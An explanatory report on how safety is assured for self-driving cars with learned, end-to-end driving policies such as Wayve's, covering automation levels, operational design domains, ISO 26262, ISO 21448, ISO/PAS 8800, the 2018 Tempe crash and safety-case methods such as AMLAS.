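# Assuring the safety of AI-driven cars across driving domains

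## What does it mean to assure a car that has learned to drive?

Safety assurance is the work of showing that a product is safe enough to use, both before it reaches the public and for as long as it stays in service. A safety assurance framework for a self-driving car is the set of claims, methods, evidence and checks that a developer uses to show this and that others, such as regulators and insurers, use to judge it. Engineers developed most of these methods for machines whose behaviour was written down in advance. In a growing number of cars, however, a model trained on recorded driving makes most decisions about speed and path, and no engineer has written down what it will do at a particular junction. Such a car has a *learned driver*. Wayve, a London company that Alex Kendall founded in 2017, builds one and intends to run it in many cities and many makes of car.

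### Assistance and automation

The usual classification of driving automation, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels. *SAE updates its levels of driving automation*, from Inside Autonomous Vehicles, summarizes them in plain language. At Levels 0 to 2, the human driver remains in charge, even when the car steers, brakes and accelerates all at once. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. At Level 3, a human may still have to take over when the car requests it. A Level 4 car drives itself under limited conditions, and a Level 5 car drives itself without those limits. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, in stated conditions, without human supervision.

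Assuring an ADS differs from assuring a driver-assistance system mainly in who catches a mistake. The developer of a driver-assistance system may count on an attentive person at the wheel, so the safety claim is that a supervising driver can correct the kinds of errors the system makes, at the rate it makes them. The developer of an ADS has no such person. SAE International includes crash avoidance among the functions of the ADS, so the developer has to show what the car does in rare emergencies as well as on the ordinary commute. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, points out in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that governments have separate rules for human drivers and for vehicles, and that neither set suits a vehicle that drives itself. Liability may also shift. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous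 Driving 2.0*, Kendall describes "eyes-off" driving as the stage at which a carmaker can take liability for the drive.

Wayve's service in London shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of evidence. On 3 September 2026, Wayve and Uber began offering rides anywhere in London except the airports, in Ford Mustang Mach-E cars with a human supervisor behind the wheel (Wayve, 2026). The Straits Times reports in *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* that the operator briefly took back control at an intersection near Big Ben during a demonstration two days earlier. A month of supervised rides without a crash would be evidence about the software and the supervisor together. To learn about the software alone, an assessor would have to work out, for every takeover, what the car would have done without it.

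### How a driving policy is learned

A *driving policy* is the rule that turns sensor input and a route into steering and speed commands or a short planned path. In a learned driver, the rule is a neural network, and training sets the numbers inside it.

The most common training method is imitation. Engineers record sensor data and the drivers' actions while people drive, then adjust the network until its output for the same sensor data is close to what the human did. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach back to ALVINN, an early network that mapped images of the road to steering commands. Plain imitation was ambiguous at junctions, because the same view calls for different steering depending on where the passenger wants to go. Researchers fixed this by adding a command such as "turn left" to the input.

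A learned policy's small errors can also compound, and this weakness has proved harder to remove. Human drivers spend nearly all their time in sensible positions on the road, so the recordings contain few examples of a car in a bad one. If the car drifts slightly, it enters a situation that is rare in the training data, where the policy's output is less reliable, and it drifts further. Guan and colleagues describe this continuing until the car leaves its route or collides. One remedy, used in ChauffeurNet, was to add artificially disturbed positions to the training data so that the network had examples of recovery to imitate. An engineer who tests the model by replaying a recording and comparing its output with the human's may find close agreement throughout and still miss the fault, because the car in a replay never leaves the human's path.

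In *reinforcement learning*, the network acts in a simulator or on a road, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher numerical reward. Wayve began with this method, and Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* recounts its first demonstration, in which a system learned to drive in a day from camera footage and occasional corrections by a safety driver. Guan and colleagues judge reinforcement learning less dominant than imitation in this field, and most useful as an addition to it, for interacting with other traffic and recovering from the policy's own errors. The difficulty with reinforcement learning is that someone must write the reward, and training does not account for anything the reward leaves out.

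Wayve now describes its system as a *foundation model*, a large network that its developer first trains on broad data and then adapts to particular uses. Wayve's data are mostly ordinary driving. Its president, Erez Dagan, told Auto Express in *Hello Wayve!* that the company needs only video recorded while people drove, and he argues that this captures far more rare events than methods that rely on hand-labelled examples. For scenes too rare or dangerous to record, Wayve generates synthetic video with a model called GAIA. According to Kendall's interview with Sequoia Capital, one base model serves all the fleets Wayve works with and takes more than 99 per cent of the cost, time and effort. Engineers then specialise it for a given set of sensors and compress it to run on the car's own computer. This saves work, but the network in the car is a smaller, altered version of the base model, so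 an assessor cannot assume that test results for one apply to the other.

### Modular systems, end-to-end models and the designs between them

Older self-driving systems divide the work among modules. A perception module locates vehicles, people and lane markings, a prediction module estimates where the vehicles and people will go, and a planning module picks a path. Many also rely on detailed maps prepared in advance. An *end-to-end model* is a single network, or a chain of networks trained together, that turns sensor input into a planned path or control command.

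According to Guan and colleagues, each module in a modular system has a clear technical objective, and engineers can interpret its failures with relative ease, but the interfaces between modules are weak points. A perception module can score well on a detection measure that has little bearing on good planning, and it may pass on a summary that lacks something the planner needed. Dagan describes the same problem to Auto Express as "information bottlenecks". An end-to-end model avoids these bottlenecks, but its main drawback is that it is harder to assure. In a modular car, an engineer can require that the perception module detect a pedestrian at 60 metres and test that requirement separately. An end-to-end model may have no point at which "pedestrian" appears as an output, so most of the evidence must come from the behaviour of the whole car.

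Many current designs lie somewhere in between. UniAD, which Guan and colleagues treat as a turning point, keeps detection, tracking, mapping and prediction as recognisable stages but trains them all to serve the final plan. Other designs place a safety filter alongside the learned planner. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that combining a rule-based system with a learned one often gets the worst of both. Yet in the same interview he said that more data alone will not make hallucinations go away, and that the architecture has to be "safe by design". An assessor therefore learns little from the label "end-to-end". It is more useful to know which intermediate outputs a system produces and whether the plan depends on them, because a display that correctly marks every cyclist provides no assurance if the planner does not use that information.

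### Where the car may drive, and where it will

Every ADS below Level 5 has limits. Its *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its developer designed it to operate safely. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British national standards body, lists environment, geography, time of day, and features of the traffic or road among these conditions. The *target operational domain* (TOD) is the set of real conditions the system may encounter where it is deployed. BSI (2023) notes that a TOD may contain conditions outside the ODD.

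Suppose a car not designed for snow goes into service in London, where it occasionally snows. Snow is outside the car's ODD but inside its TOD. Fraunhofer's *Safety implications of transitioning through operational design domains* gives the example of one car following another on a highway, where slippery roads severely reduce the maximum braking force and so change the safe following distance. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. For illustration, a car travelling at 50 km/h that slows at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road stops in about 14 metres. On packed snow, slowing at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 48 metres.

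The developer cannot prevent snow in London, so the car needs a way to detect that it is about to leave its ODD and a safe way to respond. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft of the international standard ISO 34503, requires an ADS to compare the conditions around it with its ODD in near real time. When an exit is imminent, the car should switch to a degraded mode, hand over to a user who is ready to drive, or bring itself to a condition of minimal risk, such as a stop in a safe place. This requires a precisely defined ODD. If a car can cope only with light rain, below 2.5 millimetres an hour, the ODD should specify that limit under the draft. The draft also acknowledges that no practical ODD will cover everything in a TOD.

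*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) makes the designer responsible for ensuring that the system runs only inside its ODD and switches off elsewhere. It also calls the TOD a superset of the ODD, which fits the snow example but is not always true. If a developer designs a car for motorways and streets but releases it only in a city centre, the ODD contains conditions that the TOD lacks.

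A few more terms complete the vocabulary:

- A *scenario* describes events as well as conditions: on a wet street at dusk, a van stops and a cyclist pulls out around it. An ODD fixes the wet street and the dusk but not who does what.
- *Verification* checks a system against its specification. If the specification requires 1.5 metres of clearance from a cyclist, a test measures the clearance.
- *Validation* checks whether a system that meets its specification is in fact safe in real use. It should expose, for example, a specification whose writers forgot cyclists with trailers.
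- *Residual risk* is what remains after the developer has applied every safety measure. In the snow example it includes the interval between the first settled snow and the car's safe stop.
- A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

### One driver for many cities and cars

A *driving domain* is any set of driving conditions: places, road types, weather, light, traffic and local rules. A claim that an AI can drive in every domain has to cover motorways and back streets, different cities and countries, and every season. It also has to cover different vehicle models, because camera positions and braking response vary between them.

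Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that one model drove in 90 cities in 90 days, under supervision and without retraining. The model had no earlier data from about 13 of those cities (14 per cent). ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that performance in the United States approached the British level after 500 hours of American data, collected over eight weeks, and that performance on a new vehicle platform improved eightfold after 100 hours of data from that vehicle. These are the company's own claims, and they concern how quickly the model adapts to new domains. An eightfold improvement is a ratio, so nobody can calculate from it how often the car would crash without a supervisor.

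Kendall gave Sequoia Capital a more specific account of what carries over. He reports nearly uniform figures across countries for safety and for "flow", the smoothness of the drive. Navigation, road signs and local customs, which he groups as "utility", have needed more local learning. For example, the model had to learn to turn right at a red light in the United States and to wait in Germany. But a car that turns right on red where pedestrians expect it to wait has made a safety error, even if its developer classes the error under utility.

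The commercial plan depends on this transfer. Ingenia reports that Wayve plans to license its software to carmakers, and that Nissan is due to use it for driver assistance in 2027. *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars within 2 years* (Lambert, 2026) describes another production agreement, with Mercedes-Benz. The Straits Times reports that Wayve plans to go to Tokyo with Uber, and then to ten more cities. Kendall says that a separate network for each application would overload the company.

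Separate approvals could overload it too. Twelve cities and three makes of car (Ford, Nissan and Mercedes-Benz) give 36 combinations, and Kendall speaks of iterating the large models "month on month". If every combination needed a new approval for each monthly version, that would be 432 approvals a year, even without separate approvals for summer and winter. This figure is only illustrative, since not every car will offer automated driving in every city. Kendall says that each new market has required exponentially less data than the one before, but an approval that starts from scratch takes about as much work the twelfth time as the first. This is why Wayve and WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, set up DriveSafeAI, a project that Zenzic's *DriveSafeAI* describes as developing an assurance method that can scale to different ODDs.

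A good argument for domain-by-domain approval, however, is that a separate check in each place may find faults that appear only in local conditions. A shared base model is another reason for care, because one fault in it can simultaneously affect every city and every make of car that uses it.

Suppose a developer has tested one learned driver in inner London and proposes to release it in a second city, in the same car and with the same software. Snow lies in the second city for several weeks each winter, and trams run along its main streets. London's trams run only in its southern suburbs, where the developer did not test. Much of the London evidence looks relevant, because the car has dealt with buses, cyclists, roadworks and people who step off the kerb without looking. The developer could leave snow outside the ODD and accept that the fleet will stand idle for part of the winter, provided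 that the car can stop safely if snow begins during a trip. It could also refine the model for snow. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* lists snowy weather among the conditions for which Wayve's model was being refined with German data. Trams are harder to exclude, because a car that avoided them would have to avoid the main streets. A tram cannot swerve and takes a long distance to stop, and at some stops its passengers step down into the traffic lane. The base model's data from other countries may well include trams, but the developer would still have no London test result showing that the car stops for people getting off.

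## Why does conventional functional safety not settle whether a learned driver is safe?

Carmakers show that a car's electronics are safe by following ISO 26262, an international standard first published in 2011, with a second edition in 2018. A developer who takes a learned driver to a city with trams has to follow it too. The standard deals with *functional safety*, which means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. But a learned driver can run someone over even when nothing in the car is malfunctioning.

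### From a hazard to an integrity level

Work under ISO 26262 begins with the whole vehicle. Engineers list the ways in which a function could malfunction. The brakes, for example, might fail to act, or act when nothing is in the way. The engineers combine each malfunction with the driving situations in which it could occur, and rate every combination on three scales:

- *Severity* runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
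- *Exposure* measures how often the car is in the situation, from E0, so unlikely that engineers may disregard it, to E4, which includes situations that arise on almost every drive.
- *Controllability* measures how likely the driver or the other people involved are to avoid the harm. It runs from C0 to C3, and C3 means that fewer than nine in ten could normally do so.

A table in the standard turns the three ratings into an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. When all three ratings are at least 1, their sum determines the level. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, the developer's ordinary quality management is enough.

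Suppose a driverless car is approaching a pedestrian crossing at 50 km/h. The ADS commands the brakes to stop for someone on the crossing, but the brake controller does not respond. A pedestrian hit at that speed may well die, so the severity is S3. A car in a city encounters people crossing on nearly every trip, so the exposure is E4. Nobody is at the wheel, and the engineers cannot count on the pedestrian to jump clear, so the controllability is C3. These ratings add up to 10, which gives level D. The engineers then write a safety goal, for instance that the car shall brake whenever the ADS commands it, and assign it level D.

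These ratings depend on assumptions about who is supervising the car and where it drives. If the same car had an attentive supervisor who could usually brake in time, controllability might be C2, which would lower the level to C. If the car ran only on motorways, where pedestrians are very rare, exposure might be E1 and the level for this hazard would drop to A. The brake controller would probably still need a high level because of other hazards, such as queues of stationary traffic. So even in conventional functional safety, a developer who moves a car into a new driving domain has to reassess the ratings.

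Engineers derive increasingly detailed requirements from the safety goal. One might state how quickly the brake controller must acknowledge a command, and another that a second circuit must take over if the controller fails to do so. Each software requirement is linked to the code that implements it, and that code to its tests. An assessor can pick any requirement and find the test that checks it, or any piece of code and find the requirement it serves. The tests also have to exercise the code thoroughly. At level D, the standard highly recommends that they cover both outcomes of every branch and show that each condition in a compound decision can affect the result on its own.

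### Requirements, code and coverage in a neural network

This chain depends on a written specification of what the component should do. *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025), by safety consultants at Critical Systems Labs, contrasts conventional software with machine learning on this point. In conventional software, engineers specify the requirements and base the design and testing on them. In machine learning, an algorithm generates the model from training data, and confidence in the model depends heavily on testing because there are no specified requirements to check it against.

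Developers can write the requirement "the car shall detect all pedestrians", but they cannot break it down into smaller requirements that a programmer could implement one by one. A first attempt to specify "pedestrian" might describe an upright figure between one and two metres tall that moves at walking pace on two legs. This leaves out wheelchair users, crawling toddlers and anyone sitting on the kerb. An engineer could add a clause for each of them, but would then need another for a person carrying a mattress. Developers use a trained network for this task because nobody has managed to complete the definition.

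Tracing requirements to code fails too. The code that runs a neural network is short and repetitive. It multiplies numbers, adds them up and applies a simple function, layer after layer. The network's response to an image depends on its *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers set by training. No particular weight implements the requirement to stop for wheelchair users, since most weights affect the output for most images. A reviewer could therefore check every line of the code and correctly find no mistakes without learning whether the car will stop for wheelchair users.

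Code coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network. The same routines run for every image, so one photograph of an empty car park can execute every line. Many networks contain a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A programmer may write this as a branch, but a single image will normally produce many numbers of both kinds and so take the branch both ways. The test report could then show complete statement and branch coverage before the network has been tested on an image of a person. In a brake controller, complete branch coverage at least means that the tests have visited every case the programmer thought to distinguish.

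### Harm without a fault

In ISO 26262, a *fault* is an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail. Learned drivers have faults like any other software. A stray particle may flip a bit in the memory that holds the weights, which is a random hardware fault. A bug in the training software may swap the labels for buses and trams, which is a systematic fault because every copy of the network will have it. ISO 26262 offers methods for dealing with both kinds of fault.

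But suppose the memory is sound, the labels are right, and the network performs exactly the calculation its developer intended. It still fails to detect a woman on a crossing in low winter sun, because few of the training images looked like that. There is no broken part to repair, and every healthy copy of the network will give the same wrong output for the same input. This weakens one of the main defences in functional safety, a second computer. It protects against random faults because two computers rarely break at the same time, but if both run the same network on the same images, both will miss the woman.

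ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers failures of this sort under the name *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). According to Joyce and colleagues, ISO 26262 addresses whether engineers have implemented the specified function correctly, while ISO 21448 addresses whether the specified function is itself safe enough.

The central term in ISO 21448 is *functional insufficiency*, a limit of specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing has malfunctioned. An insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour only under a *triggering condition*, such as low sun, so a car that has one may drive safely for months. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as when a supervisor stops watching the road.

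ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For the London developer who wants to enter the tram city, buses at bus stops are known and, after much testing, not hazardous. Snow is known and hazardous. The tram stop where passengers step down into the traffic lane may be hazardous without the team knowing it. Many other scenarios will be unknown to the team but not hazardous.

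Most of the work is finding unknown hazardous scenarios and then making the known ones safe. Before release, the developer has to argue that the hazardous scenarios still unknown add only an acceptable amount of risk. Nobody can list them, so the argument has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how rarely long periods of varied testing still reveal a new kind of problem. This is a problem for a learned driver that moves to a new city, because two years of testing in London may leave few surprises there without showing how many remain in the new city.

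### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own ADS, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US federal crash investigators' report, describes problems that we can sort into faults and insufficiencies. These are not the investigators' own categories, although they do write of the system's "functional limitations".

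The ADS detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph. It first classified her as a vehicle, later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, the ADS did not use emergency braking when it could only make a crash less severe, and it relied on the operator to act. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

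The investigators found no defect in the Volvo's brakes, lights, suspension, electrical system, wheels or tyres that could have affected how the car performed. An assessor who had checked only those parts would have passed it.

The wrong labels look like a performance insufficiency, with a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road as the triggering condition. The specification also had a gap, because Uber had not programmed the car to react to jaywalkers, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter account of the crash, adds that the software reset its tracking each time the label changed, losing the record of movement that would have shown Herzberg heading into the car's path. If Uber's engineers designed the tracker that way, this too was an insufficiency of specification. If a programmer left out a step that the design called for, it was a systematic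 fault. An investigator cannot tell which it was from the behaviour alone and has to know what the engineers intended.

Uber certainly intended the ban on emergency braking. *Blind Spot* gives the car's speed at 1.2 seconds before impact as 40 mph, so it was about 21 metres from Herzberg. If the car had braked then, with the brakes taking 0.3 seconds to take hold and then slowing it at 7 metres per second squared, a reasonable figure for a dry road, it would have hit her at about 22 mph instead of 39. This rough calculation gives an idea of how much the design decision affected the crash, even though every component carried it out correctly. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during automated driving, and according to the NTSB it did not replace their full capabilities.

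The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It named Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Under ISO 21448, an operator getting bored and using a phone is foreseeable misuse, so a developer should plan for it. A hazard analysis that assumed an attentive operator would have produced a favorable controllability rating and missed this risk.

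Uber later told NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). If Uber's claim is right, the car's sensors and brakes were good enough to avoid the crash.

Investigators could reconstruct all this partly because Uber's system had separate stages, which recorded a label and a predicted path for each object. After a similar crash involving an end-to-end model, they might have the camera images and the planned path, but very little to explain how the model got from one to the other.

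### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, usually called ISO/PAS 8800. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. It covers AI in the safety-related systems of series-production vehicles and concentrates on machine learning.

ISO/PAS 8800 builds on the two older standards, tailoring ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extending ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It does not cover hazard rating, because engineers do that for the whole vehicle under the older standards. ISO's August 2024 draft listed Parts 4 (system development), 6 (software) and 8 (supporting processes) of ISO 26262 as the parts to be tailored, but the published introduction refers only to the series as a whole. One annex of ISO/PAS 8800 lists the gaps in ISO 26262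 for machine learning, and another deals with identifying "software units" inside a neural network.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) considers ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient for a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge, because the system has no complex sensors. A learned driver does depend on complex sensors and on a correct estimate of what is happening around the car, so its developer also needs ISO 21448.

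#### The causal chain

ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a chain of causes and effects that connects a weakness in a model with harm on the road. In the tram city, the chain might start with training recordings that contain few people stepping down from trams. As a result, the network is poor at predicting where such people will go, which is a functional insufficiency. One evening a tram stops and its doors open, which is the triggering condition. The network produces a path that passes the open doors at full speed. This is an *AI error*, a wrong output from the AI component. A simple checker might catch the error, and engineers could give that checker the strict integrity requirement. If no other part of the car catches the error, the car drives past the doors and hits a passenger. A fault such as corrupted memory can also start the chain at the second step.

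It is much easier to draw the chain than to establish that it is true. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) compares the kinds of evidence that safety standards require with what methods for explaining AI models can supply. SHAP, a popular method, ranks input features by how much each contributed to an output, but a ranking does not show what caused what. In one failure that the paper examines, the cause was a change in image brightness, which SHAP ranked eighth.

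The paper argues that the early search for hazards needs causal models, which represent causes and effects as a network of arrows. It tests one using 1,996 real driving clips, disturbed in seven ways and fed to a model that combines vision, language and driving. A direct comparison of clean and disturbed clips found that all seven disturbances affected the planned path, but the causal model connected only brightness, darkness and image noise to it. Fog, rain, motion blur and blocked sensors were missing from the graph. A developer could therefore give an assessor a diagram that has the required form but leaves out fog. The argument for causal models also depends on a strict reading of "causal" in ISO/PAS 8800, and the paper acknowledges that other readings would favour them less.

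#### The AI safety lifecycle

ISO/PAS 8800 also lays out an *AI safety lifecycle*, the sequence of work from the first requirement to the car in service. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes it as an iterative process based on the V-model, an engineering scheme that pairs each design step with a test. The developer starts an assurance argument and defines safety requirements for the AI system, then prepares the data, for which ISO/PAS 8800 lists safety-related properties such as completeness. Next, the developer trains the model and tests first the component and then the system around it. Once the car is in service, the developer collects field data, periodically re-evaluates the argument and retrains the model where necessary. The team can return to an earlier stage from any later one.

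Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, follows a stop-sign detector through most of these stages. Engineers first analyse the vehicle to set a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. From this they derive the requirement that the component must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of the video frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. Other requirements limit false detections and position errors. The engineers then combine these requirements into a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare and obstruction. They collect data, train many candidate models and select one. People who took no part in the development assemble the data for the final check. In artificial haze, the selected model met the required score only up to the middle of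 the haze scale. The lifecycle requires the developer to report such a limit to the engineers responsible for the rest of the car, who could, for example, exclude dense fog from the ODD.

Hawkins's example also shows how much depends on the way a requirement on the vehicle is turned into one on the component. A detector that meets the 95 per cent requirement overall could still miss a few signs completely, because fog or a branch across the sign affects every frame in the approach. If misses instead occurred independently in 5 per cent of frames, the chance of missing a sign in ten consecutive frames would be about one in ten trillion. Location creates a similar problem, because the photographs in the example come from Germany and the car is for British roads. The engineers remove the signs that Britain does not use, but the photographs still lack any British signs that Germany does not have.

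*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues more generally that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and that the older standards do not provide this translation for Level 3 systems. In Hawkins's example, the permissible number of missed signs also comes from an analysis that the example does not carry out. If an end-to-end model has no stop-sign output, engineers have no output to test against a 95 per cent requirement, and the network itself must meet almost all of the vehicle's risk target.

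#### Revisions under way

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026 and has abandoned two earlier proposals for a multi-part specification. On 7 October 2026 it registered the first two parts of a full International Standard as new projects. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain definitions and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain general requirements and the lifecycle, which ISO intends later parts to refine for particular methods such as machine learning. Registration is an early stage, so developers will have to work with the 2024 document for some time. Work on two supporting reports, including *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, began in June 2026. ISO is also revising ISO 26262 and registered a project for a new version of its Part 7, on production and operation, in October 2024.

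The corresponding cross-industry document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report from January 2024. It covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It sorts AI technologies into classes. Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for Class I, but a learned driver clearly does not belong in that class. The report's apparent successor is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification in several parts with the same title. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as a set of requirements, whereas TR 5469 gave only guidance. Part 3, on examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

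### What functional safety still covers well

ISO 26262 still applies to a learned driver, which depends on computers, a battery, brakes and steering, any of which can fail. Hawkins notes that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to meet ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and conventional systematic faults.

Engineers have good methods for handling faults in these parts. Two processor cores can run the same instructions and compare results, and memory can detect and correct flipped bits. A second power supply, brake circuit or steering motor can take over if the first fails. The standard's target for level D is that random hardware failures violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours of operation. In a fleet of 10,000 cars that each run ten hours a day, that limit would allow about one such failure every two years and nine months. Engineers can estimate the rate from the known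 failure rates of components, but they have no comparable figures for a network's errors at tram stops.

Functional safety is harder to achieve without a human driver. If power steering fails in an ordinary car, the driver can usually still turn the wheel with more effort. A driverless car has to keep enough steering, braking and computing power after a first fault to reach a safe stop on its own.

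Most functional safety evidence also stays valid in a new city, because it concerns the vehicle. A brake controller that passed its tests for London will respond to commands in the same way in the tram city, although the engineers should check the effects of cold and road salt. A different make of car, with different brakes, needs new evidence. A new city is a much bigger change for the learned driver, because triggering conditions come from streets, weather and the habits of other road users. The developer therefore has to begin a new search for what might go wrong around trams.

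## What must a safety case for a learned driver show?

After searching for tram hazards, the developer will have hazard lists, test reports, training logs and a good deal of expert opinion. None of these is enough by itself to show that the car may carry passengers. A safety case sets out the reasoning that connects this evidence to the decision to release the car, so that people who disagree can challenge it.

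### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car gives way to passengers who step down from a tram into its lane". *Evidence* is a record that is relevant to the claim, such as the results of 500 trials on a test track. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it must include reasons why results from trials with actors, who know that a car is coming, should hold on a wet Friday night in the city. The *context* is the city, car, software version and speeds that the claim covers.

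*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a safety argument holds only while its context still applies. A safety case for Wayve's base model would therefore not automatically cover the compressed version in the car.

Many engineers draw the case as a diagram in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN). Claims, called goals, go in rectangles, and evidence goes in circles. A parallelogram holds the strategy for dividing a goal into smaller ones. Other symbols hold context, assumptions and justifications, and a small diamond under a goal means nobody has supported it yet. Engineers often want to reuse an argument from an earlier safety case, but Paterson and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous if the argument does not suit the new system. To reduce that danger, they use argument patterns, which are diagrams that keep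 the general structure of a good argument and leave blanks for the details of each system.

For the tram city, the top claim might be that one named version of the learned driver, in one model of car, is acceptably safe to carry passengers without a supervisor inside its ODD, which excludes snow. Seven smaller claims could support it:

| Part | Claim | Main evidence | How far the London evidence helps |
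|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The safety requirements cover the city's hazards | Hazard analysis, review by tram drivers | Little for trams |
| Data | The data contain the conditions that matter | Dataset records and audits | Few passengers leaving trams |
| Training | The team chose this model for sound, recorded reasons | Development log | Carries over if the model is unchanged |
| Model tests | The model meets its requirements on data its developers never saw | Independent test results | Good for buses and crossings |
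| Integration | The whole car meets them too | Simulation, track and road tests | Mostly good, apart from cold and road salt |
| Operation | The car stays in its ODD, and staff find and correct problems | Tests of safe stops, incident records | Partial, because snow now matters |
| Organisation | Competent people can delay a release | Audits, records of delayed releases | Good, apart from new local staff |

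The last row affects safety in practice. Investigators of the Tempe crash named Uber's risk assessment and its oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

The top claim depends on all seven claims being true, which makes it weaker than it looks. If an assessor were 95 per cent confident in each, and the doubts were unrelated, the chance that all seven were true would be 0.95 to the power of seven, or about 70 per cent.

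### What each stage of AMLAS produces

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, gives the most detailed instructions for the parts of the case that concern a trained model. Each of its six stages produces documents and a piece of argument, and together the pieces form a safety case for the model.

1. *Scoping* produces the safety requirements allocated to the component, along with descriptions of the component, the car and the environment. The requirements do not yet mention machine learning. The case also states an assumption, that the hazard analysis of the whole car found the right requirements.
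2. *Requirements* turns these into measurable targets for performance and for robustness, meaning that performance holds up as rain, light and similar features vary. The team must also show that the targets preserve the original intent, through expert review or by simulating a car that meets them.
3. *Data management* produces requirements for the data, a written justification of them and three datasets, for development, internal testing and verification. The requirements cover relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. A log records how the team made the data, and validation results show whether the data meet the requirements.
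4. *Learning* produces the model, a log of design decisions with the reasons for them, and the internal test results.
5. *Verification* produces test results from people independent of the developers, with a justification of the data they used.
6. *Deployment* produces the results of integration tests in realistic operating scenarios and a log of the model's erroneous outputs.

Paterson and colleagues want development data to be balanced and complete. They want verification data to include a disproportionate number of difficult but realistic cases, gathered by people who are trying to make the model fail. Mathematical proof can supplement the tests by showing that no small change to an image will alter the output, but current methods cannot handle many of the networks that industry uses.

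AMLAS is mainly for *supervised* learning done before release, in which every training example comes with a correct answer. A learned driver trained by imitation partly fits this description, since each recording pairs sensor data with what the human did. But there are many acceptable paths down a street, whereas a photograph of a stop sign has only one correct label. For example, two good drivers may leave quite different gaps behind a stopped tram. If the model's path differs from the recorded one, the team still has to decide whether the model's path is wrong.

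### What SACE, UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 add

A component's safety case depends on requirements that come from outside the component. The University of York emphasises that AI is one element in a wider system, which its companion method SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) addresses. For the tram city, a SACE case would describe the operating context and its hazardous scenarios, how the car should respond to them, and what happens when the car leaves that context, for instance because snow starts to fall. This work supplies the requirements that AMLAS takes as given. According to the Lloyd's Register Foundation, York has since combined both methods with a third, on ethics, in what it calls the BIG Argument.

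UL 4600, an American standard, is most useful for finding omissions in a safety case. UL describes it as claim-based and says that it prescribes the topics a safety case must address. The developer chooses the claims and evidence under each topic, and the standard sets no pass mark for the car's driving. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) says that the third edition, the current one, added lorries. The scope statement in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) assumes that no human supervises the driving, so a developer could not rely on a supervisor like those in Wayve's London cars. The scope does include human contributions such as maintenance, which a team focused on its neural network could easily overlook.

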